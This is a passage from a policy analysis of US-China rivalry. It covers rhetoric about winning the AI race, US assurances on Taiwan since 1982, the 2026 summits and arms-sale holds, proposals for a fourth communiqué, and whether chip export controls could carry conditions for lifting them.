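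Chinese officials interpret TSMC's American investment differently. In July 2026 Chen Binhua called it a "token of allegiance" in a strategy of relying on the United States to pursue independence, according to Global Times' *Taiwan island’s DPP authorities assists US in seizing the island’s competitive industries* (2026). In this account the factories are meant to secure American protection for separatists. In October Trump told a campaign rally that the United States would soon make half the world's chips, and at another he repeated his claim that Taiwan had stolen the American industry. A journalist then asked the Taiwan Affairs Office whether Washington was tightening its hold on Taiwan's semiconductors. The spokesperson, Zhang Han, did not address Washington's role and instead blamed Taiwan's government for squandering the work of generations, as 观察者网's *特朗普透露与魏哲家通话，国台办批民进党当局“崽卖爷田不心疼*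 (2026) reported.

At least one Chinese scholar has treated the transfer as a reason to act. In a May 2022 speech, Chen Wenling, the chief economist of a state think tank in Beijing, said that if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia, China must recover Taiwan and seize TSMC. She added that China must not let the company's move to the United States fully succeed. This is close to what Powers-Riggs and Bresnick fear, but Chen is an economist with no authority to order a seizure, and her call for one was conditional on sanctions.

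Beijing, then, complains of containment when it objects to talk of winning in AI, but brings up independence in connection with chips when it is responding to something Taipei has done or might do. This could mean that acts alarm Beijing while words merely annoy it. But it may only reflect who was answering, since the Foreign Ministry takes questions about AI and the Taiwan Affairs Office takes questions about Taiwan. The office also speaks to Taiwanese voters, and Beijing gains politically from telling them that their government is giving away the island's best industry, even if no one in Beijing is alarmed.

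### Who would speak differently

Restrained rhetoric would have to involve more people than the president. In July 2025 most of the "beat China" message was coming from inside the AI industry, according to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025), and the industry had a direct line to the White House through Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks. Glaser, Weiss and Christensen supply the rules for talking about Taiwan, and Triolo's objection to winner-takes-all thinking supplies one for AI. Applied to the language of recent years, they would lead to something like this:

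| Speaker | What would go | What could stay |
|---|---|---|
| President | Claims that the winner in AI wins everything | The wish to have the strongest AI industry |
| Congress | Treating any loss of the American lead as a threat in itself | Warnings about particular dangers, such as cyberattacks |
| Security officials | Taiwan as a "critical node"; a lead "as large as possible" | Opposition to the use of force; reasons for particular controls |
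| AI companies | Any Chinese lead as a grave danger to the world | Specific risks; competition for customers |
| Taipei | Chip controls or factories abroad as proof of loyalty to Washington | Licensing rules that cover buyers from many countries |

Nothing in the last column requires the United States to stop competing, and Chinese state media do not ask for that either. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, 梁 (2026) asks whether the leading powers can compete and cooperate without letting rivalry harden into "domination or permanent confrontation". China also uses competitive language, such as the instruction in its latest five-year plan to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development" (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*).

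The phrase about the largest possible lead comes from Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, who used it to explain the 2022 chip controls. Tarun Chhabra, who worked under Sullivan and now heads national security policy at Anthropic, defended it in a September 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He thinks that China's armed forces will get whatever Chinese technology companies can make, that China is planning for a war with the United States, and that AI will more likely than not become transformative within three years. He concludes that it would be a mistake to let the race become close. He says Western governments did not aim to keep the Soviet Union just two generations behind during the Cold War, and that this more relaxed standard became popular after the Soviet collapse, when the United States no longer had an enemy of that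 size.

If Chhabra is right about the danger, the phrase accurately describes a policy he thinks is correct. American officials could stop using it and keep the policy, but Chinese officials would see the same restrictions with a softer explanation, and might trust the explanation less. Calmer language works better for those with a narrower aim, such as keeping particular chips out of weapons programmes, because it accurately describes what they want. Talk of Taiwan as an asset is easier to give up, because an official can support arms sales and oppose an invasion without explaining what the island is worth to the United States.

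### "Whoever wins AI wins"

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's essay, a reporter asked Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins." ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) also quoted the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, who wanted some safety measures but said that losing the American edge to China would be a national security threat.

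A restrained president would have stopped after "that way". His aim and his answer to the question, which was about domestic regulation, would have been just as clear. The last four words add the claim that the loser has no second chance, which is the belief that causes the harm in Triolo's argument.

Xin Qiang, an expert on the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, said that containing China was taking up more of American AI policy and that safety risked being pushed aside. He warned that a "winner-takes-all approach" would make it harder to agree on common rules, according to the Global Times article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). He did not mention Taiwan, although he often comments on it.

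The remark did not spoil the summit either. When Xi visited the White House later that month, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the American account that Lonergan cites. On 29 September, days after the agreement, Trump said that AI would have only winners and losers, with no second place. *特朗普：美中两国正在人工智能领域争夺领导地位* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社), reports that the Foreign Ministry had meanwhile welcomed dialogue and cooperation through the new channel.

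So the visible damage from the phrase was some bad press in China. Diplomacy would not necessarily reveal whether it also changed what Xi expects to happen to Taiwan. A leader who had privately concluded that the Americans meant to win for good would still have reasons to accept a dialogue, since it might slow them down or help him learn how far they had got.

### Does Beijing discount words?

A common objection to calmer language is that governments plan around what a rival can do and ignore what it says. If so, Chinese leaders look at chip restrictions, arms sales and factories, and a gentler speech changes nothing. The reaction to Amodei's essay gives this some support. His call for a slowdown was, on its face, the opposite of Trump's talk of winning. Yet Chinese experts quoted in another Global Times article, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), saw the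 same aim behind both. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, said that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running".

It is not a clean test, though, because Amodei had asked for tighter chip controls in the same essay. The experts were responding to that policy as well as to his softer language, and any government would give the policy more weight. In an Associated Press report on the Chinese reaction, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described Beijing's difficulty by asking what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricts China's access to computing power. A fairer test would change the language while leaving the controls alone, or explain a limit on the controls in the same speech.

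AI progress is also harder to observe than the military forces the objection concerns. Satellites can count warships, but they can't show how good an unreleased model is. According to Axios, even people in the industry could not agree in 2025 on what "smart" meant or say with confidence which of two models was smarter. Short of spying, statements by laboratory heads are therefore some of the better evidence Chinese leaders have for judging whether the United States is about to pull far ahead. These statements carry more weight than most diplomatic language, which is one reason for companies to be careful with them. But executives also want to impress investors, so Beijing has reason to discount their more excited forecasts. And if executives who expected a breakthrough suddenly went quiet about it, China might worry more.

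The experimental evidence on calmer language is only indirect. In a 2019 study, Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe reported two survey experiments in China about territorial and maritime disputes. Weiss is also one of the three specialists who made the case for assurance over Taiwan. One experiment used an invented crisis and the other reminded people of real events. Respondents thought worse of their government if it explicitly threatened force and then did nothing, but they approved of vague tough talk even when no action followed. They also accepted restraint more readily when officials justified it by promising future success.

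This suggests that Beijing can answer an American boast with a boast of its own and do nothing more without losing support at home. If so, public anger over heated language about AI is less likely to push Chinese leaders into a fight than some accounts imply. But Weiss and Dafoe tested what Chinese citizens think of their own government's words, not of American statements about AI, and their respondents do not decide whether to invade Taiwan. Triolo fears that a few people at the top will come to believe that time is running out, and a survey of the public isn't good evidence of what those few believe.

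There is therefore a modest case for calmer language. It takes little effort, deprives Chinese officials of an argument they already use, and might matter most where Beijing has the least information. It is unlikely to outweigh a new blacklist or factory in the same week. The advice on Taiwan has better evidence behind it, since Chinese officials have said outright that they think the United States is using the island against them, but have not said that they expect to lose it because an American company builds AGI first.

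## Would restating US policy on Taiwan reassure Beijing?

Restating American policy on Taiwan would address Beijing's fear of permanent separation, whatever its source, without requiring the United States to give up any chips. Advocates of a restatement are still mostly Taiwan specialists concerned with Taiwan policy in general. Michael Swaine (2025), a China specialist at the Quincy Institute, thinks that if Beijing decides Washington has abandoned the old understanding, it will very likely rely more on force and give up on peaceful unification. One of the acts he says weakened the understanding was a House of Representatives vote in June 2025 to support Taiwan's admission to the International Monetary Fund, which only sovereign countries can join. The Stimson Center's *How to Avoid a War over Taiwan* criticizes several administrations for "rhetorical inconsistency and slippage" and recommends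 that the present one make past American commitments credible again.

### The four formulas

American officials have used or considered four formulas. All of them are political statements with no force in law.

| Formula | What Washington promises | What it stays free to do |
|---|---|---|
| It "does not support" Taiwan independence | To give a declaration of independence no help or encouragement | Stay neutral if Taipei moves that way; accept independence if Beijing ever agrees to it |
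| It "opposes" Taiwan independence | To stand against independence however it comes about | Sell arms, though Beijing could call every sale a breach |
| It opposes unilateral changes to the status quo by either side | To object to a declaration by Taipei, and to force or coercion by Beijing | Accept any change on which the two sides agree |
| It accepts any peaceful outcome acceptable to both sides | Not to obstruct a unification that Taiwan's people freely choose | Reject a settlement made under threat |

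The United States usually says it "does not support" Taiwanese independence. Beijing wants it to say "opposes", and according to Chatham House's *Trump's approach to Taiwan could jeopardize its future* (2026), it also wants Washington to endorse unification as a goal. Saying "opposes" would more or less commit Washington to trying to stop independence, whereas "does not support" allows it to do nothing. The stronger wording would also rule out an agreed separation, however unlikely, and would be hard to reconcile with the US practice of taking no position on sovereignty over the island.

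A US statement opposing Taiwanese independence would help Beijing mostly because Beijing defines independence so broadly. Its officials apply the word to much more than a formal declaration, and in June 2026 one of them applied it to Taipei's plans for AI chip controls. Beijing could cite the US statement against arms sales, official visits or Taiwan's presence in an international organisation, and accuse Washington of breaking its word. Taiwanese voters would meanwhile hear that their main supporter had sided with China on the central question.

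The third formula is less attractive to Beijing because it covers a Chinese blockade as well as a Taiwanese referendum. Its meaning also depends on what counts as the status quo. James Kelly, the State Department's senior official for East Asia, told Congress in 2004 that Washington was against unilateral moves to change the status quo "as we define it".

The fourth sounds the blandest, but it comes closest to the third condition in China's Anti-Secession Law, which allows Beijing to use force once it judges that peaceful unification has become impossible. This matters in the earlier invented example, where Beijing put the chance of permanent separation at 0.5 and would attack above 0.6. Suppose the 0.5 consists of a 0.1 chance that Taiwan formally declares independence and a 0.4 chance that it drifts away permanently without a declaration. If Beijing completely believed a promise about independence,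 the chance of separation would fall only to 0.4. If Beijing half believed a promise to accept peaceful unification, and so halved its estimate of drift, the chance would fall even further, to 0.3.

That second promise reassures Beijing less if Taiwan itself is drifting away from unification. Long-running opinion polls show that few Taiwanese want unification, and the formula gives them a veto, so a Chinese leader could fully believe it and still expect unification never to happen.

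### The promise to reduce arms sales

The United States made its largest concession to Beijing on arms sales to Taiwan in the communiqué of August 1982. It stated that it did not seek a long-term policy of arms sales, that sales would not exceed the level of recent years in quality or quantity, and that it intended to reduce them gradually. In an internal memorandum, declassified in 2019, President Reagan made the reduction depend entirely on China's commitment to a peaceful solution, and tied the quantity and quality of the weapons to the threat from the mainland. In July 1982, Washington had also told Taipei, as one of the Six Assurances, that it had set no date for ending sales.

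For about ten years Washington roughly kept the promise. It gradually lowered the value of its arms sales, though it also let American companies help Taiwan build its own fighters and warships. Then in September 1992, during an election campaign, President George H. W. Bush announced the sale of 150 F-16 fighters. China protested and stayed away from talks among the five big powers on limiting arms sales to the Middle East, but it did not threaten Taiwan with force over the sale. In December 2025 Washington approved a package worth $11.1 billion, the largest up to then.

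Beijing regards this as a broken promise. Washington replies that its pledge to reduce arms sales depended on China seeking a peaceful solution, and that this condition lapsed when China began to build up the forces facing Taiwan. Both have a case, because the communiqué mentions China's policy of striving for a peaceful solution and says the United States had it in mind, but does not state that the reduction depends on it. The wording was vague enough for both governments to sign in 1982, and for each to accuse the other of cheating since. The Cato Institute's *One China Needs Update* argues that every part of the old structure rests on "potentially incompatible expectations" of this kind, and that China's military growth has made them impossible to manage.

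### A visa and two rounds of missiles

In April 1995 Secretary of State Warren Christopher told his Chinese counterpart that a visit by Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, would be inconsistent with America's unofficial relations with the island. Lee wanted to speak at Cornell, his old university. Congress then voted for the visit by 396 to 0 in the House and 97 to 1 in the Senate, and on 22 May President Clinton gave way. No communiqué forbade a private visit, but Clinton's decision reversed a specific assurance that the Secretary of State had given Beijing about a month earlier.

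China recalled its ambassador and in July fired missiles into the sea north of Taiwan. In March 1996, shortly before the island's first direct presidential election, it fired more missiles into waters near Taiwan's two main ports. Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. Lee won the election with 54% of the vote.

This is the clearest case of a broken assurance followed by force, and supporters of restated policy are right to cite it. But in August 1995, between the two rounds of missiles, Clinton reportedly sent President Jiang Zemin a secret letter saying that the United States would "oppose" Taiwan independence. If the reports are right, Beijing fired the second round even though it already had the wording it wants today. It may have put little trust in a private letter after Washington broke its assurance about the visa. Or China's leaders may have been trying to sway Taiwan's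 voters, which no American letter could have done.

### Clinton's "three noes" and Bush's rebuke

On 30 June 1998, at a discussion in a Shanghai library, President Clinton said that the United States did not support independence for Taiwan, did not support "two Chinas" or "one Taiwan, one China", and did not believe that Taiwan should join organisations that require statehood. These positions became known as the three noes. His officials had used most of these phrases before, but no president had said them all aloud in China.

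Washington has largely kept to the three noes that Clinton stated in Shanghai. It has never recognised Taiwan as a state or backed its admission to the United Nations, although some later officials used looser language. In October 1998 Taiwan's senior negotiator visited the mainland and met Jiang, the highest-level contact for years. But the improvement in relations was brief. Within weeks of Clinton's statement, Congress had passed near-unanimous resolutions supporting Taiwan, and in July 1999 Lee described relations across the strait as "special state-to-state relations". Alarm at what Clinton said is usually counted among his reasons.

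The Clinton administration publicly distanced itself from Lee and repeated its one-China policy. China flew more fighters over the strait and held exercises, but it fired no missiles near the island this time. So the assurance may have helped contain the crisis, though it may also have helped cause it. In February 2000 Beijing published a policy paper that added Taiwan's indefinite refusal to negotiate as a ground for using force, a precursor of the third condition in the 2005 law. The same month, Clinton added that any settlement needed the assent of Taiwan's people.

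President George W. Bush gave Beijing the bluntest assurance of all, though he had begun as the president friendliest to Taiwan in a generation. In 2001 he said he would do "whatever it took" to help the island defend itself. But by late 2003 Taiwan's president, Chen Shui-bian, was planning a referendum on China's missiles to coincide with his bid for re-election. On 9 December, with the Chinese premier Wen Jiabao beside him in the Oval Office, Bush said he opposed any unilateral decision by either side to change the status quo, and that Chen's words and actions suggested he might be willing to make one.

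Conservatives in Bush's own party accused him of siding with a dictatorship. His statement also had an effect in Taipei. Chen softened the referendum questions, the referendum failed in March 2004 because too few people voted on it, and in his second inaugural address Chen promised to keep sovereignty and territory out of his plans to revise the constitution. Beijing thanked Bush, and there was no military crisis. Yet Beijing still passed the Anti-Secession Law in March 2005.

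| Assurance | Did Washington keep it? | What Beijing did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1982: fewer arms over time | For about ten years | Protested and left arms talks after the F-16 sale |
| 1995: no visa for Lee | For about a month | Fired missiles in 1995 and 1996 |
| 1998: the three noes | Largely | Resumed talks with Taipei; added a new ground for force in 2000 |
| 2003: opposition to unilateral changes | Yes, and pressed Chen again before a 2008 referendum | Passed the Anti-Secession Law; avoided a military crisis |

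Four cases are limited evidence, particularly since China's armed forces were far weaker in all of them than they are now. Still, they suggest that Beijing punishes broken assurances more reliably than it rewards kept ones, and that an American statement can lower the risk of war by influencing Taipei. Bush's rebuke probably did so by making Chen more careful, whatever Chinese leaders privately thought of Bush.

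### A sentence that disappeared

On 13 February 2025 the State Department removed the sentence "we do not support Taiwan independence" from its online fact sheet on relations with Taiwan. It called the change a routine update and said its policy had not changed. In the new text, the department still opposed unilateral changes from either side, and called for a resolution free from coercion and acceptable to the people on both sides. China's Foreign Ministry complained that Washington had gone backwards on its commitments and told it to correct its mistakes.

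The Biden administration had removed the same sentence in May 2022, and restored it within weeks after China objected. Beijing learns little when officials repeat a phrase they have used for thirty years, but it notices at once when they leave it out. Restating the policy is therefore only modestly useful, mainly as a way to avoid alarming Beijing unintentionally.

### What the presidents said in 2026

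Trump and Xi did not discuss Taiwan when they met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, according to Robin Hu's *The Busan silence*. They discussed it at all three of their meetings in 2026, and each time Beijing gave the fullest account of what they said.

In Beijing in May, Xi called Taiwan the most important issue between China and the United States and warned of "clashes and even conflicts". The initial American account of the meeting left Taiwan out, according to *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Trump later said he had listened to Xi's concerns but "didn't make a comment on it", according to FPRI's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026). But he suggested to reporters that Taiwan had a leader who "wants to go independent", and said "I’m not looking to have somebody go independent".

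Analysts disagreed about the American silence. Thomas Shattuck of the University of Pennsylvania told the Taipei Times that leaving Taiwan out showed that it was not up for negotiation. That may well have been the intention, but the omission also let Beijing describe the American position without needing an American to confirm it. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* records that Beijing announced after the May meeting that it had the "impression" that the United States "does not agree with or accept" Taiwan's moving towards independence. This wording is stronger than "does not support".

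In Washington in September, Xi went further and told Trump he hoped the United States would adhere to the "correct position" of opposing Taiwan independence, as though it already held that position. The White House fact sheet on the visit concentrated on trade and did not mention Taiwan, unlike the Chinese account, according to Focus Taiwan's *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks* (2026). The day the fact sheet came out, David Perdue, the US ambassador to Beijing, said in a television interview, "We don't support independence," and added that Xi had "gotten that message", according to AsiaOne's *Arming Taiwan an important US interest, Taipei official says after Trump-Xi summit* (2026).

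The clearest assurance of the year came on 19 November in Shenzhen. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, Trump told Xi that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence", and Xi asked the American side to "do the right thing" on Taiwan. ABC News quoted Xinhua slightly differently, with Xi saying that Washington must "keep doing" the right thing, which would mean that Beijing was reasonably content with what Trump was doing.

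Beijing evidently puts some value on the standard American formula, since it chose to print it when it could have left it out or claimed something stronger. But an assurance known mainly from a Chinese news agency is weak, because an American president who wanted to abandon it could say he never used those words. The same sentence in a White House document would reveal no new policy and would be harder to disown.

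### The weapons Trump held back

While the two governments exchanged statements, the White House held back the largest arms package it had ever prepared for Taiwan. According to eNCA's *What's holding up Washington's $14bn arms sale to Taiwan?* (2026), an explainer by the news agency AFP, the $14 billion package includes Patriot missiles, an automated command system and a 360-degree radar. All three are for the T-Dome, a layered air defence that Taiwan is building against Chinese missiles and aircraft. Congress informally cleared the sale in January 2026, and Taiwan's legislature voted money for it in May. The only remaining step was for Trump to formally notify Congress.

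The Trump administration has given more than one reason for delaying the arms package for Taiwan. The Takshashila Institution's *New Arms and A Leg To Stand On* reports that the acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, told a Senate hearing the package was "paused" because the Pentagon needed the interceptors for the war on Iran. It adds that Taipei said nobody had told it about a pause. The Reagan Foundation's *A False Sense of US-China Security* quotes Trump himself as saying "I’m holding that in abeyance and it depends on China". In a November report for ABC News' *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (2026), the Taiwanese defence scholar Kuo Yu-jen played down the role of politics in the delays, saying that American factories can't make so many missiles quickly. Taiwan was already waiting for almost $30 billion of weapons it had ordered, and the first two of its long-delayed F-16Vs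 had arrived only in October.

A delayed arms sale could in principle be a credible signal of restraint, but the explanations for the delay undermine it. If the missiles are needed for Iran, the delay shows nothing about American intentions in Asia. If they are a bargaining chip, Washington is offering to stop the sale in exchange for concessions, and will presumably go ahead if China doesn't make them. Neither explanation gives Beijing reason to believe that it will be safe as long as it holds back.

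The hold also strains the Six Assurances. Two days before flying to Beijing in May, Trump was asked whether the United States should still sell Taiwan weapons, and said he would "have that discussion with President Xi", according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *How Taiwan Fared During the Trump-Xi Summit* (2026). Strictly, the assurance about consulting Beijing covers only what Washington had agreed to by July 1982, so it doesn't bar later presidents from raising the subject. But every administration since had treated it as if it did. Asked about it, Trump dismissed the assurances as old.

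Bonnie Glaser, one of the three specialists who made the case for assurance in 2023, wants the arms package to go ahead. In the German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan*, published on 9 November 2026, she and Noah Munk count the current hold as the fourth major disruption of arms sales in 21 years, after pauses in 2005–2006, 2007–2008 and 2011–2015. They argue that China takes the hold as proof that it has a say in the timing of sales, if not a veto, and that the longer the hold lasts, the angrier Beijing will be when it ends. They recommend starting soon with a small batch. An American official told AFP in October that the chances of splitting the package had "gone way up".

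Their argument is consistent with the 2023 essay, which called for assurances that did not weaken the threat. China has not visibly reciprocated. Its aircraft and ships kept approaching Taiwan almost every day during the months of the hold.

### A new joint communiqué

Under the most developed proposal for restating the policy, China would give public assurances in return. Stephen Wertheim, a historian of American foreign policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made the proposal in *How Trump and Xi Can Pull Back From the Brink*, published in *Foreign Affairs* shortly before the Busan meeting. He wants the two governments to issue a fourth joint communiqué or, if they can't agree on one text, parallel statements. His proposal concerns Taiwan policy in general, and he does not tie it to competition in AI.

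Washington would make two statements:

1. The United States does not and will not support Taiwan independence, and opposes any unilateral change to the status quo by either side, towards independence or towards unification.
2. It welcomes any resolution, including unification, that the two sides reach peacefully and without coercion and that people on both sides accept.

Beijing would do the following in return:

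1. State publicly that it has no deadline for unification and will make every effort to achieve it peacefully. Xi said something like this to President Biden in 2023, but China has never made it an official public position.
2. Treat the centreline of the strait as a buffer again, hold fewer and smaller exercises, and stay out of the zone that extends 24 nautical miles from Taiwan's coast.

The new parts on the American side are the words "will not" and the mention of unification. Wertheim hopes the future tense would discourage Taipei from declaring independence in the belief that Washington would accept it afterwards. He would refuse both of Xi's larger requests, that the US say it "opposes" independence and that it support "peaceful reunification". Opposing independence would rule out a friendly separation, and supporting "reunification" would back one outcome and, with the prefix "re-",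 accept Beijing's account of history. Carnegie's own newsletter, *What Price Should America Pay for Peace?* (2025), summarised China's half of the bargain as renouncing force. The detailed terms sensibly require less, since Xi has said he will never promise that.

The military half of the Chinese offer is more valuable than the pledge to set no deadline for unification. Taiwan publishes daily counts of Chinese aircraft and ships, so anyone could see within a week whether Beijing was respecting the centreline of the Taiwan Strait. The pledge would be easy to make, and Xi could break it at any time. Wertheim responds that a leader who attacked after making it would look two-faced, and that more of Asia would then side with Taiwan.

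The American half has a similar weakness. He expects commitments in a communiqué to be "sticky", because a later president would have to contradict them openly. But the 1982 communiqué contained an explicit commitment to limit arms sales to Taiwan, and George H. W. Bush contradicted it in 1992 by approving a sale of F-16s to win votes in Texas, where they were made. A promise not to support independence would probably last longer, because no American jobs would depend on breaking it.

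To show that Beijing responds to words, he points to President Lai's speeches. China staged blockade-style exercises directly after three major addresses in which Lai said the two sides were "not subordinate to each other", and held no large drills after two milder speeches in May and October 2025. This pattern is suggestive, but Beijing was evidently reacting to more than Lai's tone, because it held another large exercise around the island at the end of December 2025, days after Washington approved the $11.1 billion arms package.

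At least one prominent Chinese scholar, Wu Xinbo of Fudan University, has asked for something close to this. In *The Case for a Grand Bargain Between America and China* (*Foreign Affairs*, December 2025), he wanted Washington to reaffirm that it would accept any formula acceptable to both sides, which he called consistent with existing American policy. He also wanted Washington to use its leverage to stop Taipei from crossing lines such as revising the constitution to pursue independence. Beijing, he wrote, should then make a "good-faith effort" to curtail its military activities around Taiwan. Wu does not speak for Xi, and he did not ask for the word "opposes", as Xi did. What he offers from China is also vaguer than what he asks of the United States. Still, his article shows that someone in the Chinese policy world considers the fourth formula worth having.

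Lyle Goldstein, of the think tank Defense Priorities, would go much further towards Beijing's position. In RealClearWorld's *Time for a ‘Fourth Communique’ To Stabilize U.S.-China Relations* (2026), he proposed that Washington stop merely acknowledging the Chinese view and say that it "recognizes" Taiwan as part of China. This would conflict with the one-China policy, which takes no position on sovereignty, although Goldstein maintains that it fully conforms. An American government that had recognised Taiwan as Chinese territory would also find it harder to argue that an attack on the island concerned other countries. His military suggestions are better. Since "words are cheap", he would tie the text to commitments each side can check, such as an end to American sales of certain long-range missiles in return for an end to Chinese flights across the centreline. Jiang Zemin suggested a vaguer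 trade, limits on Chinese missiles for limits on American arms sales, when he visited Bush's ranch in 2002, but Bush did not take it up. Any such deal would mean bargaining with Beijing over Taiwan's weapons, which Taipei believes the Six Assurances rule out.

*A Tale of Two Presidents in Beijing*, a paper from ICAS, a Washington institute for China–America studies, advises Xi to drop his request and instead invite Trump to support the 1992 Consensus, in whatever indirect language Trump likes. The Consensus is an understanding between Beijing and the Kuomintang that there is one China, though the Kuomintang adds that each side may interpret this for itself. It allowed Beijing and Taipei to talk when the Kuomintang governed Taiwan. Lai's party rejects it, so American support would amount to taking sides in Taiwan's politics little more than a year before its presidential election.

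Neither government has tried an exchange so far. USCNPM's *After Beijing, the Real Deal is Restraint* notes that the Beijing summit in May 2026 produced no signed declaration or new communiqué. The later agreements on military and AI channels did not address Taiwan's status. In Shenzhen, the presidents agreed to draw up an "action plan" for what they call a constructive relationship of strategic stability. Beijing wants to base that relationship on the three existing communiqués, according to CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, so any new wording on Taiwan would most likely appear in the plan.

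### Taipei, and the fear of the next demand

After each summit, Taiwan's government has said that nothing has changed. Its deputy foreign minister, Francois Wu, told reporters after the September meeting that American policy had not changed, despite Beijing's push for Washington to say it opposes Taiwanese independence. He also asked whether concessions over Taiwan would serve American interests, and reminded Washington of the island's semiconductors. ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026) reports that the defence minister, Wellington Koo, said the American side had assured him its policy was unchanged. Wang Hung-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, said of the summit that "many things we thought would be very bad didn't happen".

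Taipei has good reason to sound calm whatever it thinks, because an open quarrel with Washington would expose a gap that Beijing wants to widen. But Washington has said for decades that it "does not support" Taiwanese independence, and Taipei is plainly more worried about new wording and weapons that don't arrive. Taiwanese are split about evenly on whether American troops would help them if China invaded, and polls have hardly changed in five years. This suggests that the public, at least, could hear the usual statement again without losing confidence. Wertheim proposes that Washington consult Taipei before and during any negotiation and tell it what the US will not trade away.

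Critics object that every assurance invites a demand for a larger one. Brookings' *Trump's dangerous Taiwan gamble* argues that Trump's visible sympathy for Xi's view will "embolden Beijing to increase pressure on Taipei" and so raise the risk of a clash. CFR's *Trump Shouldn't Give China a Veto on Taiwan Arms Sales* calls the stability that the hold buys "illusory and fleeting", and warns that Trump's comments undermine Taiwan's own efforts to spend more on defence. The year's events fit the pattern of growing demands rather well. In May Trump said he was not looking for anyone to go independent. Beijing promptly said it had the "impression" that he did not accept moves towards independence, and by September Xi was asking him to "maintain" his opposition to it. Glaser and Munk, who note that Trump "did not take the bait", read this as an attempt to lock in language he had drifted towards.

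But Beijing would be asking anyway. Reuters reported in 2024 that Xi had asked Biden to change the wording to "oppose" at their summit in November 2023, and that Biden's side declined. Biden had by then said four times that he would defend Taiwan by force, so excessive softness towards China can hardly explain the request. A demand also does harm only if Washington grants it, and a government can refuse more easily if it always uses the same sentence. The wording Xi tried to build on in September was improvised.

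This reply works less well for the new communiqué than for the old formulas, because a communiqué would need new wording to be worth negotiating. Once Washington has put "will not support" in writing, Beijing might next ask for concessions on the arms sales that supposedly contradict it. Wertheim concedes that Xi might "pocket" the assurances and go on coercing Taiwan, but he says relations would then be back where they are now and China's intentions would be clearer. That is true of verbal assurances, but if Washington had also agreed to withhold weapons, Taiwan would have lost the years it needed to build them into its defences. Washington can therefore offer the assurances first and watch for Chinese military activity across the Taiwan Strait's centreline, so long as the Patriot missiles are already on their way.

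## Can export controls come with stated conditions for lifting them?

An offer to ease export controls might carry more weight in Beijing than any statement about Taiwan, because better access to chips would give China a practical benefit that a statement does not. This is one attraction of giving the controls off-ramps, or published conditions for lifting them. Off-ramps should also make the controls look like a response to something China does, and less like part of a plan to hold the country back permanently, including on Taiwan.

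An off-ramp needs five parts to work:

1. a publicly named harm that the restriction is there to prevent
2. a condition that the other side is able to meet
3. a way to observe whether it has done so
4. an official with the power to lift the rule
5. a promise not to reimpose the restriction on other grounds

A health inspector who closes a restaurant over rats imposes a restriction with clear conditions for lifting it. The owner knows what is wrong, can hire an exterminator and can ask for another inspection, and the inspector reopens the kitchen if he finds no rats. If he then closed it again because he disliked the menu, other owners in town would have less reason to hire an exterminator.

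### The chip rules since October 2022

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which American goods, and which foreign goods made with American technology, need a licence. On 7 October 2022 it began requiring licences to sell China chips above a certain level of performance. The Federal Register's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) mentions other changes, including controls on chipmaking machines and on goods bound for Chinese factories that make advanced chips.

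In December 2022 the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security said the rules aimed to limit China's use of AI and advanced computing "for military modernization and human rights abuses", according to the bureau's *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022). But the licence requirement depends on how powerful a chip is and where it is going, so it applies to a Chinese hospital as well as a missile laboratory.

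The US chip controls contain no condition that China could meet. Only the seller could avoid them, by designing a weaker chip, and Nvidia did this twice. It made the A800 and H800 to fit the 2022 limits, and BIS tightened the limits in October 2023. It then made the H20 to fit the new limits, and in April 2025 Washington required a licence for that too. Each change was defensible, because the weaker chips were still useful for AI. But the changes also gave Beijing some reason to doubt that Washington would keep a promise not to reimpose controls it had lifted.

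BIS has the power to lift the rules. The 2018 act exempts it from the usual duty to publish a draft and invite comments, so it can loosen or tighten a control overnight. Removing a company from the Entity List, the main American export blacklist, is harder. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, adds companies by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote. A single department can therefore keep a company on the list indefinitely, whatever the company does.

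### A lead with no upper limit

Three weeks before the October 2022 rules, Jake Sullivan explained the reasoning behind them in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He said Washington had previously used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

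Under the sliding scale, China could expect a chip that was off limits this year to become available once it was old enough, but the scale did not make lifting the controls conditional on Chinese conduct. The new aim of the largest possible lead removed even that expectation. A larger lead is always possible however China behaves, and Chinese progress of any kind, including in medicine or weather forecasting, makes the lead smaller.

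In Schelling's terms, an export control meant to keep the largest possible lead over China is closer to brute force than to coercion, which depends on a promise to stop. The control works by denying China chips, so it would work just as well if Beijing believed nothing Washington said.

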